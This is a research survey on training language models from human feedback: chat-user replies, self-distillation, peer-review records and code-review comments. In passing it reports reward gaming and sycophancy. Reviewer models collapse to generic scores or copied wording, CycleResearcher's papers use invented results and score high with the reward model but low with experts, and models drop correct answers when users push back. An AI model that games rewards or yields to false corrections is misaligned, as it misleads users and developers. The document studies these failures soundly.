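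The table compares both versions with similar training that ignores the user. For the first results column, OpenAI's o3 model judged which answer each of 100 WildChat users would prefer, based on that user's history. The other two columns show results from general benchmarks that use an LLM judge.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
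| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Fresh answers written without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites based on the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without a persona | 47.9% | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3% | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Adding the persona to the prompt at test time raised the first column to 54.9% for rewrites and 52.5% for user-based rewards. Ten people also compared answers and preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time.

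Most of the gain from rewriting did not depend on what users said. In the first column, rewrites added 19.5 points, of which fresh answers accounted for 13.8. The feedback mattered mainly when the judge knew what the users liked. On the general benchmarks, it added only about a point, and the persona also made little difference to the reward model's results.

Jin and colleagues may have underestimated the value of the feedback. The users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers replaced those answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on them. A complaint about a wrong date could therefore be attached to an answer with the right date.

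RLHI's rewriting also relies on a score. RLHI discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, and further filters remove pairs that look unreliable. Without this filtering, the gains shrank from around 20 points to about 3. So the filtering removes a lot of bad feedback, but it probably also removes good complaints about qualities that don't raise the reward model's score.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed out the first faulty step in each of 10,000 incorrect solutions but did not correct it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had located the faulty steps, so the simulated users were much more reliable than most real users would be.

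### Credit for each word

A rewrite can change things nobody complained about. If a model corrects the Eiffel Tower's opening year and also shortens two sentences, the policy learns to do both. *Self-distillation*, which means training a model to imitate what it would do with extra information, avoids this by keeping the original answer and working out how each word should change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the user's next message as the extra information.

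1. The policy answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The researchers add the reply to the original prompt, labeled as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. Without writing a new answer, the model calculates how probable each token of its original answer is under this new prompt.
4. Training makes a token more probable if the reply raised its probability and less probable if the reply lowered it.

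The size of the adjustment depends on the token's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning for how much better an action is than expected. For token $y_i$, it is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's reply, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before this token.

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in this table are invented to show the calculation.

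| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The comma is penalized most, because the answer should have ended there. Once the model has written "YES, water", the words "is wet" are almost certain to follow whether or not the model sees the complaint, so they are penalized very little. Training makes the comma less likely and stopping after "YES" more likely. WildReward would instead turn the complaint into a single low score for the whole answer, including the "YES", which was fine.

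### Results on 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations containing about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a collection selected for signs of feedback. The table shows each model's score before and after training. ArenaHard's hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
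|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Most scores rose, but usually by only a point or two. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard prompts fell. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at interpreting users' replies. They used Qwen3-4B to choose the learning rate for all four models, which could partly explain why it gained the most.

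Selecting the conversations helped but wasn't essential. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of random WildChat conversations, it scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval instead of 51.9, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4.

Imitating the answers in these conversations, which older models had written, cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score in half, to 18.9. Copying the answers therefore can't explain the gains here, although it accounted for most of the improvement in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. A stricter test would shuffle the replies among the conversations, as the eBay experiment did with star ratings. If the scores still rose just as much, the content of the replies would not be the cause.

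### Adapting to simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to test whether a model could learn one person's preferences while talking to them. In the first test, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who likes concise, casual summaries for beginners, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies. The trained model's summaries beat the untrained model's more than 85% of the time after 50 replies, and more than 95% after 200. The trained model did as well as an untrained model that was given a description of the user's tastes, and sometimes better. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 replies, the model quickly adapted.

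In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and introduced three compatible preferences, such as a dislike of emojis, over 1,500 replies. Qwen3-8B learned each one without forgetting the earlier ones.

These users were unusually helpful because they were told to comment only on the preferences in their profile, so nearly every reply was relevant. The same model also judged each test and was told to ignore factual accuracy. The tests show that self-distillation can quickly teach a model someone's style, but they don't show that the answers remain correct or that real users' replies would work as well.

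### Is the model a good teacher for itself?

Self-distillation can help only if the extra information improves the model's answers. Several 2026 papers examine this on problems with checkable solutions, where the extra information is a correct solution, an error message or a critique.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found that an earlier success of self-distillation on coding problems came from testing models on the problems they had trained on. They trained three models on half of the problems and tested them on the other half. Self-distillation lowered accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only whether the program passes its tests, raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. Self-distillation on one of four science subjects also lowered accuracy in the other three and in tool use, by 7 to 17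 points on average.

Adhinarta and colleagues also prove that if the better-informed model were an ideal teacher, self-distillation would change the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the true reward. But for Qwen3 models, the two directions matched poorly and were often opposed.

One reason may be that a model given the solution doesn't need to hesitate. According to *Rebellious Student* (2026), self-distillation suppresses words such as "wait" and "hmm", which models use when they reconsider a step. In its experiments, the score of a model without prior chat training fell to zero within 20 training steps.

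*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning when the model receives a critique that follows its solution step by step. This also worked better than giving the model a correct solution. The critique shows the model which of its steps to change, while a correct solution may take a different approach altogether. Few chat users write critiques that go through a solution in this much detail.

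These findings are a reason to test for lost abilities, especially after longer training, though they don't carry over directly to chat. In chat, many complaints concern style or missed instructions, and Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark in the table.

### Does self-distillation maximize the user's hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that self-distillation implicitly maximizes what the user values. They show that the advantage of a whole answer $y$, averaged over the replies $o$ that the user might give, is

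$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the user's hidden reward and $Z(x,y)$ is a correction term. The result depends on two assumptions, which they describe as idealized.

1. Each reply has some value to the user, $r(x,y,o)$, and the user is more likely to send replies of higher value. The hidden reward $r(x,y)$ is the average of these values.
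2. The model updates its beliefs like an ideal statistician. It makes an answer more probable if that answer was more likely to provoke the user's reply.

Even if both assumptions hold, the correction term can hide which answer is better, because it differs between answers. Suppose one answer pleases the user so much that any reply afterwards is worth 5, and another is so poor that any reply is worth 1. The correction terms are then also 5 and 1, so both answers have an advantage of zero. The Bradley–Terry model also leaves a constant undetermined, but that constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

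The second assumption also contradicts the example about wet water. Suppose the model gives a long answer 70% of the time, and users complain "I said YES or NO only" after half of the long answers and 1% of the short ones. An ideal statistician who heard this complaint would conclude that the answer was 99% likely to be long, so training would reinforce the long answer. In practice, the model is prompted to use the reply as guidance, so it favors an answer that would satisfy the user. The method works because real models don't behave as the second assumption requires, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments rather than from this argument.

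### When the reply is misleading

The idea that replies reveal what the user values also fails in some ordinary situations, such as when the user is mistaken. Someone who wrongly believes the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 may "correct" a right answer, even though they would rather have the true date.

The model could ignore the false correction, but models often don't. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers, depending on its stage of training, and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that challenges without new information lead models to abandon correct answers without fixing wrong ones.

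*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that models handle a challenge better when they can reason before answering. Self-distillation doesn't let them do this, because it only recalculates the probabilities of words already written. A model that rewrites its answer instead could reason first and reject a false correction.

Users also change their requests. Someone who asks for a friendly email and then writes "make it formal" may have decided to send it to a different person. The friendly email was a good answer to the original request, but self-distillation would penalize its informal words. Unrelated replies are less of a problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the advantages were close to zero in examples where the user moved on to a new topic.

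*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common these cases are by having Qwen3-8B split users' replies from WildReward's dataset into separate points and sort them into three groups.

| Type of point | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something any good answer needed | "It opened in 1889" | 19% |
| An optional refinement | "Compare its height to something familiar" | 43% |
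| Nothing usable for the original request | "Now write a poem" | 38% |

Only the first group of points clearly justifies changing how a model answers everyone, so Li and colleagues used self-distillation for that group alone. They trained a second component to decide when an optional refinement suits a new request. When they instead taught both groups to the main model, the AlpacaEval score of the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 fell from 66.4 to 64.6.

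They also compared the two routes on a benchmark with simulated users. Imitating rewrites, training on rewrites with DPO, and self-distillation on whole replies all left the average score within about 1.5 points of the untrained model's, and only one of the six results was an improvement. Their own method added 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.4 for Ministral 3. The benchmark was an easy test, since 97% of its tasks had specific, usable feedback, compared with 50% in the real conversations.

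Another problem is that a single model learning from everybody will hardly reflect unusual tastes. In Jin and colleagues' sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred serious, formal answers and 4.9% preferred casual, humorous ones, a ratio of 17 to 1. A separate copy of the model for each user, or a persona in the prompt, would serve the minority better. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish users who encourage harmful behavior from well-meaning ones.

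### Compared with a reward model

A reward model makes better use of old feedback, because it can score answers from many policies. A developer can also store rewrites and train another model on them, but they cover only the requests that users commented on. Self-distillation produces nothing reusable except the changed policy, so a developer with a new model has to process the conversations again. That may be an advantage if the new model understands the conversations better.

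Rewrites are the easiest to audit. Anyone can read the original answer, the complaint and the new answer side by side, and delete a bad example before training. In self-distillation, the advantages for a single conversation are also readable, since they show which words a reply made less likely, but nobody can read 50,000 conversations this way. A reward model's scores are hard to explain, but developers can test the model before it affects any policy, whereas with self-distillation the first thing they can test is the policy itself. Peng and colleagues' test of WildReward on harmful requests, for example, showed that it needed its check on refusals.

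The danger from one bad critic depends mostly on how much of the data that person supplies. In a batch of 14,000 conversations, a single user has little influence under any method. The risk is greater when a model learns continuously. In the test with the simulated user who liked casual summaries, 50 replies amounted to only about three updates, but those were enough to change the model's style. If a company updated a shared model this way, one persistent user could change it for other people too. Limiting updates from each user would reduce this risk.

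Errors that many critics share are more dangerous in a reward model, because it applies them to every answer it scores, including answers to requests nobody complained about. Changing the model directly ties each critique to one answer, which should limit the damage. But training still changes the whole model. Adhinarta and colleagues, for example, trained models on a single science and saw losses in other subjects.

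## Peer review as a source of reward

Scientific conferences assign several reviewers to every paper, whereas chatbot users comment only when they choose to. The machine learning conference ICLR collected 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers for 2026, about four per paper, so a developer doesn't have to guess what silent readers thought. The reviewers are specialists who give reasons as well as scores. Most research on these records trains a *reviewer model*, which critiques papers. A reward for good research would also have to work for an *author model*, a policy that writes papers.

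### What a review record contains

At ICLR, a reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks questions, and scores its soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. Reviewers also rate their own confidence. The authors reply, reviewers may change their scores, and a senior reviewer weighs the reviews before the conference accepts or rejects the paper.

| Part of the record | Possible use for an author model | Possible use for a reviewer model |
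|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | Qualities to aim for and faults to fix | Examples of criticism |
| Scores | A reward for better papers | A target to predict |
| Confidence rating | None | How much weight to give a review |
| Authors' reply | How to defend or correct a claim | Evidence of whether a criticism was fair |
| Decision | A coarse reward | A target to predict |

Existing reviews don't cover an author model's new drafts, so in practice a developer has to train a reviewer model on those reviews first and use its scores as the reward. Keeping the human reviewers' scores alongside their written comments also preserves some of what they value but can't articulate.

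Authors' replies can label each criticism without extra annotation, but these labels can be misleading because authors have reasons to dispute fair criticism and to accept unfair criticism politely. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho et al., 2026) cites evidence that replies are noisy labels of a review's quality.

A review's score and text may also refer to different versions of a paper. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and replies but discarded the scores, because the public scores usually date from after the discussion, while the criticism was written before it. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) kept the scores but matched each paper's first version with its initial scores.

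### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has twice had two independent committees review the same sample of submissions. In 2014, the committees reached different decisions on about 26% of 166 papers. In 2021, they disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

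These rates sound low, but both committees reject most papers, so they would often agree by chance. With the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees that decided at random would disagree on

$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 35\%$$

of papers. The real committees therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement expected from chance.

Agreement on accepted papers was lower. If the 2021 disagreements split evenly, half of the papers each committee accepted, or 11.5% of all the papers both reviewed, were rejected by the other. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports a similar result for 2014, when the committees agreed on around half of the papers they accepted, compared with 23.5% expected by chance.

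Random disagreement averages out over many papers, but shared biases, such as favoring well-known authors, do not. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists bias due to author characteristics among the well-known problems of peer review. ICLR and NeurIPS hide authors' names from reviewers, which should reduce this bias in the records that most reviewer models learn from. The bias is a greater concern in reviews from journals that show the names, and specialists may recognize even anonymous papers.

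### Reviews written by language models

Newer peer review records contain less human judgment. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) uses labels from the detection company Pangram, which classified 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Pangram reports that its detector never confused fully human with fully AI-generated text when tested on reviews from 2022.

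The true share is uncertain, though. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and the other 5%. They differed mainly on reviews that a person may have written and a language model polished. With those included, the detectors found AI involvement in 56% and 66% of reviews.

The share of peer reviews generated by AI has risen recently. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used a detector trained on reviews from 2021 and found that this share rose at ICLR every year from 2022 to 2025. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists estimates that almost no reviews were AI-generated before 2022, but that by 2025 about 20% were at ICLR and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications*.

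Conference rules have not kept language models out of peer review. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of them, while ICML prohibited some reviewers from using them at all. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted in a survey after ICML 2026 to using one anyway. ICML had randomly assigned some reviewers to either the ban or a policy that allowed limited help, and the policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. Because so many people ignored the ban, this is weak evidence that AI assistance itself has no effect.

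Fully AI-generated reviews seem to differ from human ones. Baumann and colleagues had two AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, and they were much higher on average. The AI reviews also reused phrases more often. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas no phrase appeared in even 1% of human reviews.

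In the real ICLR reviews, human scores predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for AI scores. Part of this difference may arise because papers usually had more human scores to average, or because senior reviewers gave less weight to reviews they suspected were AI-generated.

King and Worthington found that AI-written reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a reward model trained on AI-written reviews learns partly from another model's judgment.

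### Rewarding more than the score

The simplest way to train a reviewer model is to have it imitate human reviews. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, began this way and then used reinforcement learning. Their first reward measures how close the model's score $\hat{s}$ is to the average human score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ controls how quickly the reward falls. If $\sigma$ is 1, an error of one point gives a reward of 0.61 and an error of two points gives 0.14. The model also loses reward if its review lacks a required part.

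Without the imitation stage, the model gave nearly every paper a score of about 6. Most papers' average human scores fall between 5 and 6, so a model can earn a good reward without telling papers apart. Zeng and colleagues reduced this problem by training on fewer mid-scoring papers and more papers with very high or very low scores.

Even with the imitation stage, rewarding agreement with human scores led to generic reviews. As with other outcome rewards, a vague argument earned as much reward as a careful one.

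Zeng and colleagues therefore added an LLM judge, which compares the model's review with a reference review on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and detail. For many papers, a language model had written the reference by condensing several human reviews. The model being trained gets 1 if the judge prefers its review and 0 otherwise, and the final reward weights this result and the score-based reward equally. The table shows ratings from another LLM judge on a scale from 1 to 5.

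| Training | Analytical depth | Correct claims | Actionable suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3.99 | 4.18 | 3.97 |
| Imitation, then score-based reward | 3.96 | 4.17 | 3.90 |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 4.18 | 4.52 | 4.12 |

The full method also raised the scores' rank correlation with human scores, from 0.34 after imitation to 0.63 on 472 ICLR 2025 papers. But the only evidence that the reviews improved comes from an LLM judge, and training had rewarded the model for reviews that a similar judge rated highly.

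A program can check some qualities more directly. ProReviewer keeps a log of claims, questions and notes as it reads a paper, and every strength or weakness in its review must cite an entry. The model loses reward if it cites evidence that isn't in the log. In an audit, the cited entries supported 98.3% of its review points, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper. ProReviewer found 27% of the logical errors that researchers had planted in papers, compared with 21% for the best competing system. Fang and colleagues compared it with their own version of ReviewRL, trained with the same reward functions. They attribute ProReviewer's better reviews to the way it investigates papers rather than to the reward.

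### Scoring each criticism

PaperCritic (November 2026) is a reviewer model that is rewarded for individual criticisms and does not predict a score. A criticism is *sound* if its premises are correct, and *substantive* if it raises a moderate or serious doubt about one of the paper's main claims. Ryu and colleagues chose these criteria after seven AI researchers judged sample criticisms and explained their judgments.

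They built the training data in three steps.

1. GPT-5.2 extracted separate criticisms from the human reviews of 989 ICLR papers submitted between 2020 and 2023, and wrote more criticisms of its own. The researchers kept only those about whether a paper's claims hold up, 23,215 in total.
2. GPT-5.2 listed each paper's main claims and the evidence for them.
3. GPT-5.4 judged whether each criticism was sound and substantive.

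Only 27% of the criticisms met both standards, and 45% were unsound or too uncertain to count as sound. People wrote 62% of the criticisms but 81% of the unsound ones. The figures imply that about 12% of human criticisms met both standards, compared with 52% of GPT-5.2's.

GPT-5.4 may have been biased toward criticisms from GPT-5.2, a closely related model. Three human experts checked its labels on 226 criticisms. Its labels correlated with theirs at 0.62, about the same as the experts' correlation with each other (0.60). This suggests that the labels are about as reliable as an expert's, but it doesn't rule out the bias.

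PaperCritic first imitates the good criticisms and then trains on an F1 reward. Precision is the share of its criticisms that are sound and substantive, and recall is the share of the good criticisms in the dataset that it covers. Suppose it makes eight criticisms of a paper. Six are good, and they cover three of the six on the reference list. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.6. RM-NLHF, which rewards only matches with human reasons, would count the three good criticisms missing from the list as errors, which would lower precision to 0.375 and F1 to 0.43.

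The table shows results on 100 held-out papers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The F1 scores are averages over papers, so they can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| PaperCritic-4B | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| PaperCritic without the coverage reward | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
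| PaperCritic without the soundness reward | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| PaperCritic without the substantiveness reward | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| PaperCritic with precision based on matches | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

The same small model reached at most 23.7 with four more conventional methods, including imitation and a reward for similarity to a reference review. PaperCritic's lead over much larger models is less certain. The 95% interval for its lead over DeepSeek runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points, though the lead was wider when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge. Seven experts each compared the two models' reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's, but this sample is too small to be conclusive.

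The last row of the table is the most relevant to learning from human critiques. When only criticisms that matched the reference list counted as correct, as in RM-NLHF, the F1 score fell by 19 points. The true effect of relying on matches may be smaller, because the final evaluation defines precision the same way as the full reward, which favors the full version.

Reinforcement learning also narrowed the model's style, raising the share of its criticisms that contained "can you" from 0% after imitation to 72%. A request such as "can you provide quantitative evidence" contains few claims, so it is unlikely to rest on a false premise. Criticisms with this phrase were more often sound and more often matched the references, so the habit is partly useful. It could also be an early sign of over-optimization, in which the model learns to ask safe questions rather than identify faults.

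### From papers to code, contracts and stories

Ryu and colleagues tested PaperCritic on other kinds of work without further training. The first three rows of the table show F1 scores, and the last shows how often the model found a story's biggest problem.

| Material | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from *Nature*-family journals | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
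| Code changes | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Stories | 78 | 74 | 90 |

Training the model to imitate criticisms of ICLR papers made it worse at reviewing code, contracts and stories, but reinforcement learning then left it better at this than it was before either step. The model seems to have learned something general about looking for faults, as well as facts about machine learning papers.

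The gains came mostly from finding more of the known faults. Recall rose from 9% to 17% for code and from 15% to 37% for contracts, while precision rose by only about one point for both. PaperCritic also writes longer criticisms than the untrained model, at least about ICLR papers, and a longer criticism has more chances to match a known fault. The story test did not penalize false complaints. Researchers had deliberately introduced the faults in the contracts and stories, so those two tests measure error detection better than taste.

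It is also unclear how much human reviewers contributed to PaperCritic. GPT-5.2 wrote 73% of the good criticisms on the reference lists, and none of the ablations removes the human-written ones.

### Does predicting reviewers reward good research?

A reviewer model can predict scores well without understanding papers. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CycleReviewer, to imitate the reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers. They compared each reviewer's score with the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same paper. CycleReviewer was off by 0.92 points on average, compared with 1.16 for individual human reviewers.

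This doesn't show that CycleReviewer judged papers better than people did, because a model can have a lower error than human reviewers without reading the papers. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 3, 5 and 7. If each score is compared with the average of the other two, the reviewers are off by 3, 0 and 3 points, or 2 on average. A model that gives every paper a 5 would be off from the same averages by 1, 0 and 1, or 0.67 on average. CycleReviewer was better than such a model at telling papers apart, since it predicted 74% of decisions correctly, close to the 75% for individual reviewers. But the decisions are so inconsistent that predicting them is different from recognizing good research.

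Rewards learned from people's opinions of reviews can also miss what makes a review useful. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) used votes between pairs of reviews to weight nine measurable features. Overlap between the review's wording and the paper's received 8.67 of the 9 available points, and criticism received almost none, so a model could raise its reward by repeating the paper's words. The researchers found that a model trained with equal weights gave more substantive feedback than one trained with the learned weights. Both models earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews, yet the researchers considered the best human and AI reviews comparable in quality.

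### Training an author model on reviews

Weng and colleagues went further and used CycleReviewer's scores to train an author model, CycleResearcher.

1. The author model learns to write by imitating 12,696 accepted machine learning papers.
2. It receives the references from a recent paper and writes three new papers based on them.
3. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of each paper and averages their scores.
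4. The author model trains to prefer the highest-scoring paper to the lowest-scoring one, and the process repeats with new papers.

To save time, the researchers had the model invent its experimental results, so the reward could encourage plausible accounts of experiments but not discoveries.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score from CycleReviewer only slightly, from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. Generating 100 papers and keeping the best raised it to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to papers accepted at conferences. But three human experts who each read ten papers selected this way gave them an average of 4.8. Human reviewers had given ICLR 2024 submissions an average of 5.5, and accepted papers 6.4.

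CycleReviewer scored accepted papers lower than human reviewers did, so it wasn't simply lenient. Over-optimization probably explains the gap, because choosing the best of 100 papers favors those whose quality the reward model overestimates most. The researchers asked the experts to look for flaws, which may have made them stricter than usual, but probably not by more than two points. The experts didn't compare papers from before and after reinforcement learning, so there is no human evidence that the 0.24-point gain was a real improvement.

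*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses CycleResearcher as its example of training an author model on a reviewer model's scores. No later study appears to have trained an author model on a reward learned from human reviews and then tested the model's claims with real experiments.

An author model trained this way could learn to avoid objections without doing better research. Baumann and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite papers, giving it each paper's source text and an AI-written review. The science didn't change, but the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. The papers also became more alike. The experiment tested AI reviewers, and human reviewers may be harder to impress this way, but an author model would also be trained against an AI reviewer.

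Anticipating objections can also lead to better work. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which ICML offered to its authors, gives AI feedback on papers before submission. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck et al., 2026) reports that 31% of responding authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of the feedback. Among those with theoretical results, 35% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool helpful may have been more likely to respond, but at least some of them did more than reword their papers. CycleResearcher could only change the text, because it could not run experiments.

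## Code review and editing, where a revision follows the comment

Code reviewers and editors comment on work that someone is about to change, so the record usually contains the original work, the comment, and the revision. Chat logs and product reviews usually lack the revision. RLHI fills that gap by using a language model to predict what a complaint calls for, but in code review and editing a person has already made the change.

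### Three signals from one record

At companies such as Meta, other engineers have to review a change before it joins the shared code. They comment on particular lines, the author submits a new version, and this continues until the reviewers approve. Suppose a programmer writes this function, adapted from an example that Alenezi (2026) gives in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*:

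```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    return int(text)
```

A reviewer comments, "This accepts -3. A quantity has to be positive, so anything else should raise an error." The programmer then submits a new version:

```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    n = int(text)
    if n < 0:
        raise ValueError("quantity must be positive")
    return n
```

The comment is a critique that identifies a fault, explains it and suggests a remedy. The revision implies a preference for the second version over the first, and a developer can use that pair to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The revision also suggests that the programmer accepted the criticism, because it makes the change the reviewer asked for.

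The new version is still wrong, however. It accepts zero, which isn't positive.

### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Authors need their reviewers' approval, and renaming a variable is usually quicker than arguing about its name. A change that follows a comment may therefore show only that the change was easy to make, or that the author didn't want to contradict the reviewer. Authors also ignore good comments when they are in a hurry, or address them in a later change that isn't linked to the comment.

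Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, note that developers' experience and relationships influence code review. If junior programmers do whatever senior reviewers ask, a reward model trained on acceptance will learn to favor comments that sound like a senior reviewer's. Reviewer bias would cause a different error. If reviewers questioned women's code more often than equally good code by men, for example, the extra comments would look like evidence of more faults.

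Developers also have to decide what counts as acceptance. Code review platforms record when someone closes a discussion or changes the lines under a comment, but neither event proves that the fault is gone. In Alenezi's example, the programmer first reformats the function, which makes the comment outdated without changing what the code does. The next version rejects negative numbers but accepts zero. The third version is correct, but a later change to another function lets zero through again.

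Alenezi simulated 441 such concerns. Treating a comment as resolved once its lines had changed wrongly counted 73% of the versions that still had the fault as fixed. The simulation deliberately included partial repairs and faults that came back, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate in real projects. But companies do use such records to measure success. The appliance maker Beko, for example, reported that developers resolved 73.8% of its automated review comments, but that doesn't show that 73.8% of the comments were right.

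A better method is to turn each comment into tests and run them again whenever the relevant code changes. With tests based only on the comments, Alenezi's procedure wrongly counted a remaining fault as fixed 13% of the time and caught 88% of the faults that returned. The method only works when a program can test what the comment asks for, as with "this function should reject -3" but not "this name is confusing".

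### What reviewers' comments are worth as data

Reviewers do more than look for bugs. Alenezi summarizes field studies in which code review also made code easier to maintain, spread knowledge among colleagues and kept teams aware of each other's work. A reviewer who asks "Did you know we have a library for this?" may teach the author something useful without leading to a change in the code. A developer who counts only comments that lead to changes would treat that question as a failure.

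Data from Meta gives some idea of how many review comments are usable. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) describe a random sample of 5,000 comments, each paired with the change an engineer made in response. They had already excluded code that failed automated checks. Two experts then judged whether each comment required a code change and gave clear instructions, and whether the engineer's change did what the comment asked. About 2,900 pairs (58%) passed, though the other comments may still have been useful to the people who received them.

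Comments from public projects may be worse. In *CRScore++*, Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé (2025) trained two coding models to imitate human comments from CodeReviewer, a collection of GitHub reviews. They also trained the same models to imitate reviews by GPT-4o mini, which had access to programs that detect common faults. A final stage used GPT-4o mini's scores to create preferences between the models' own reviews. GPT-4o mini also graded the results, on a scale converted here to 0–1.

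| Training | Coverage, 3B model | Relevance, 3B model | Coverage, 7B model | Relevance, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Imitating human comments | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Imitating GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| The same, then preferences | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

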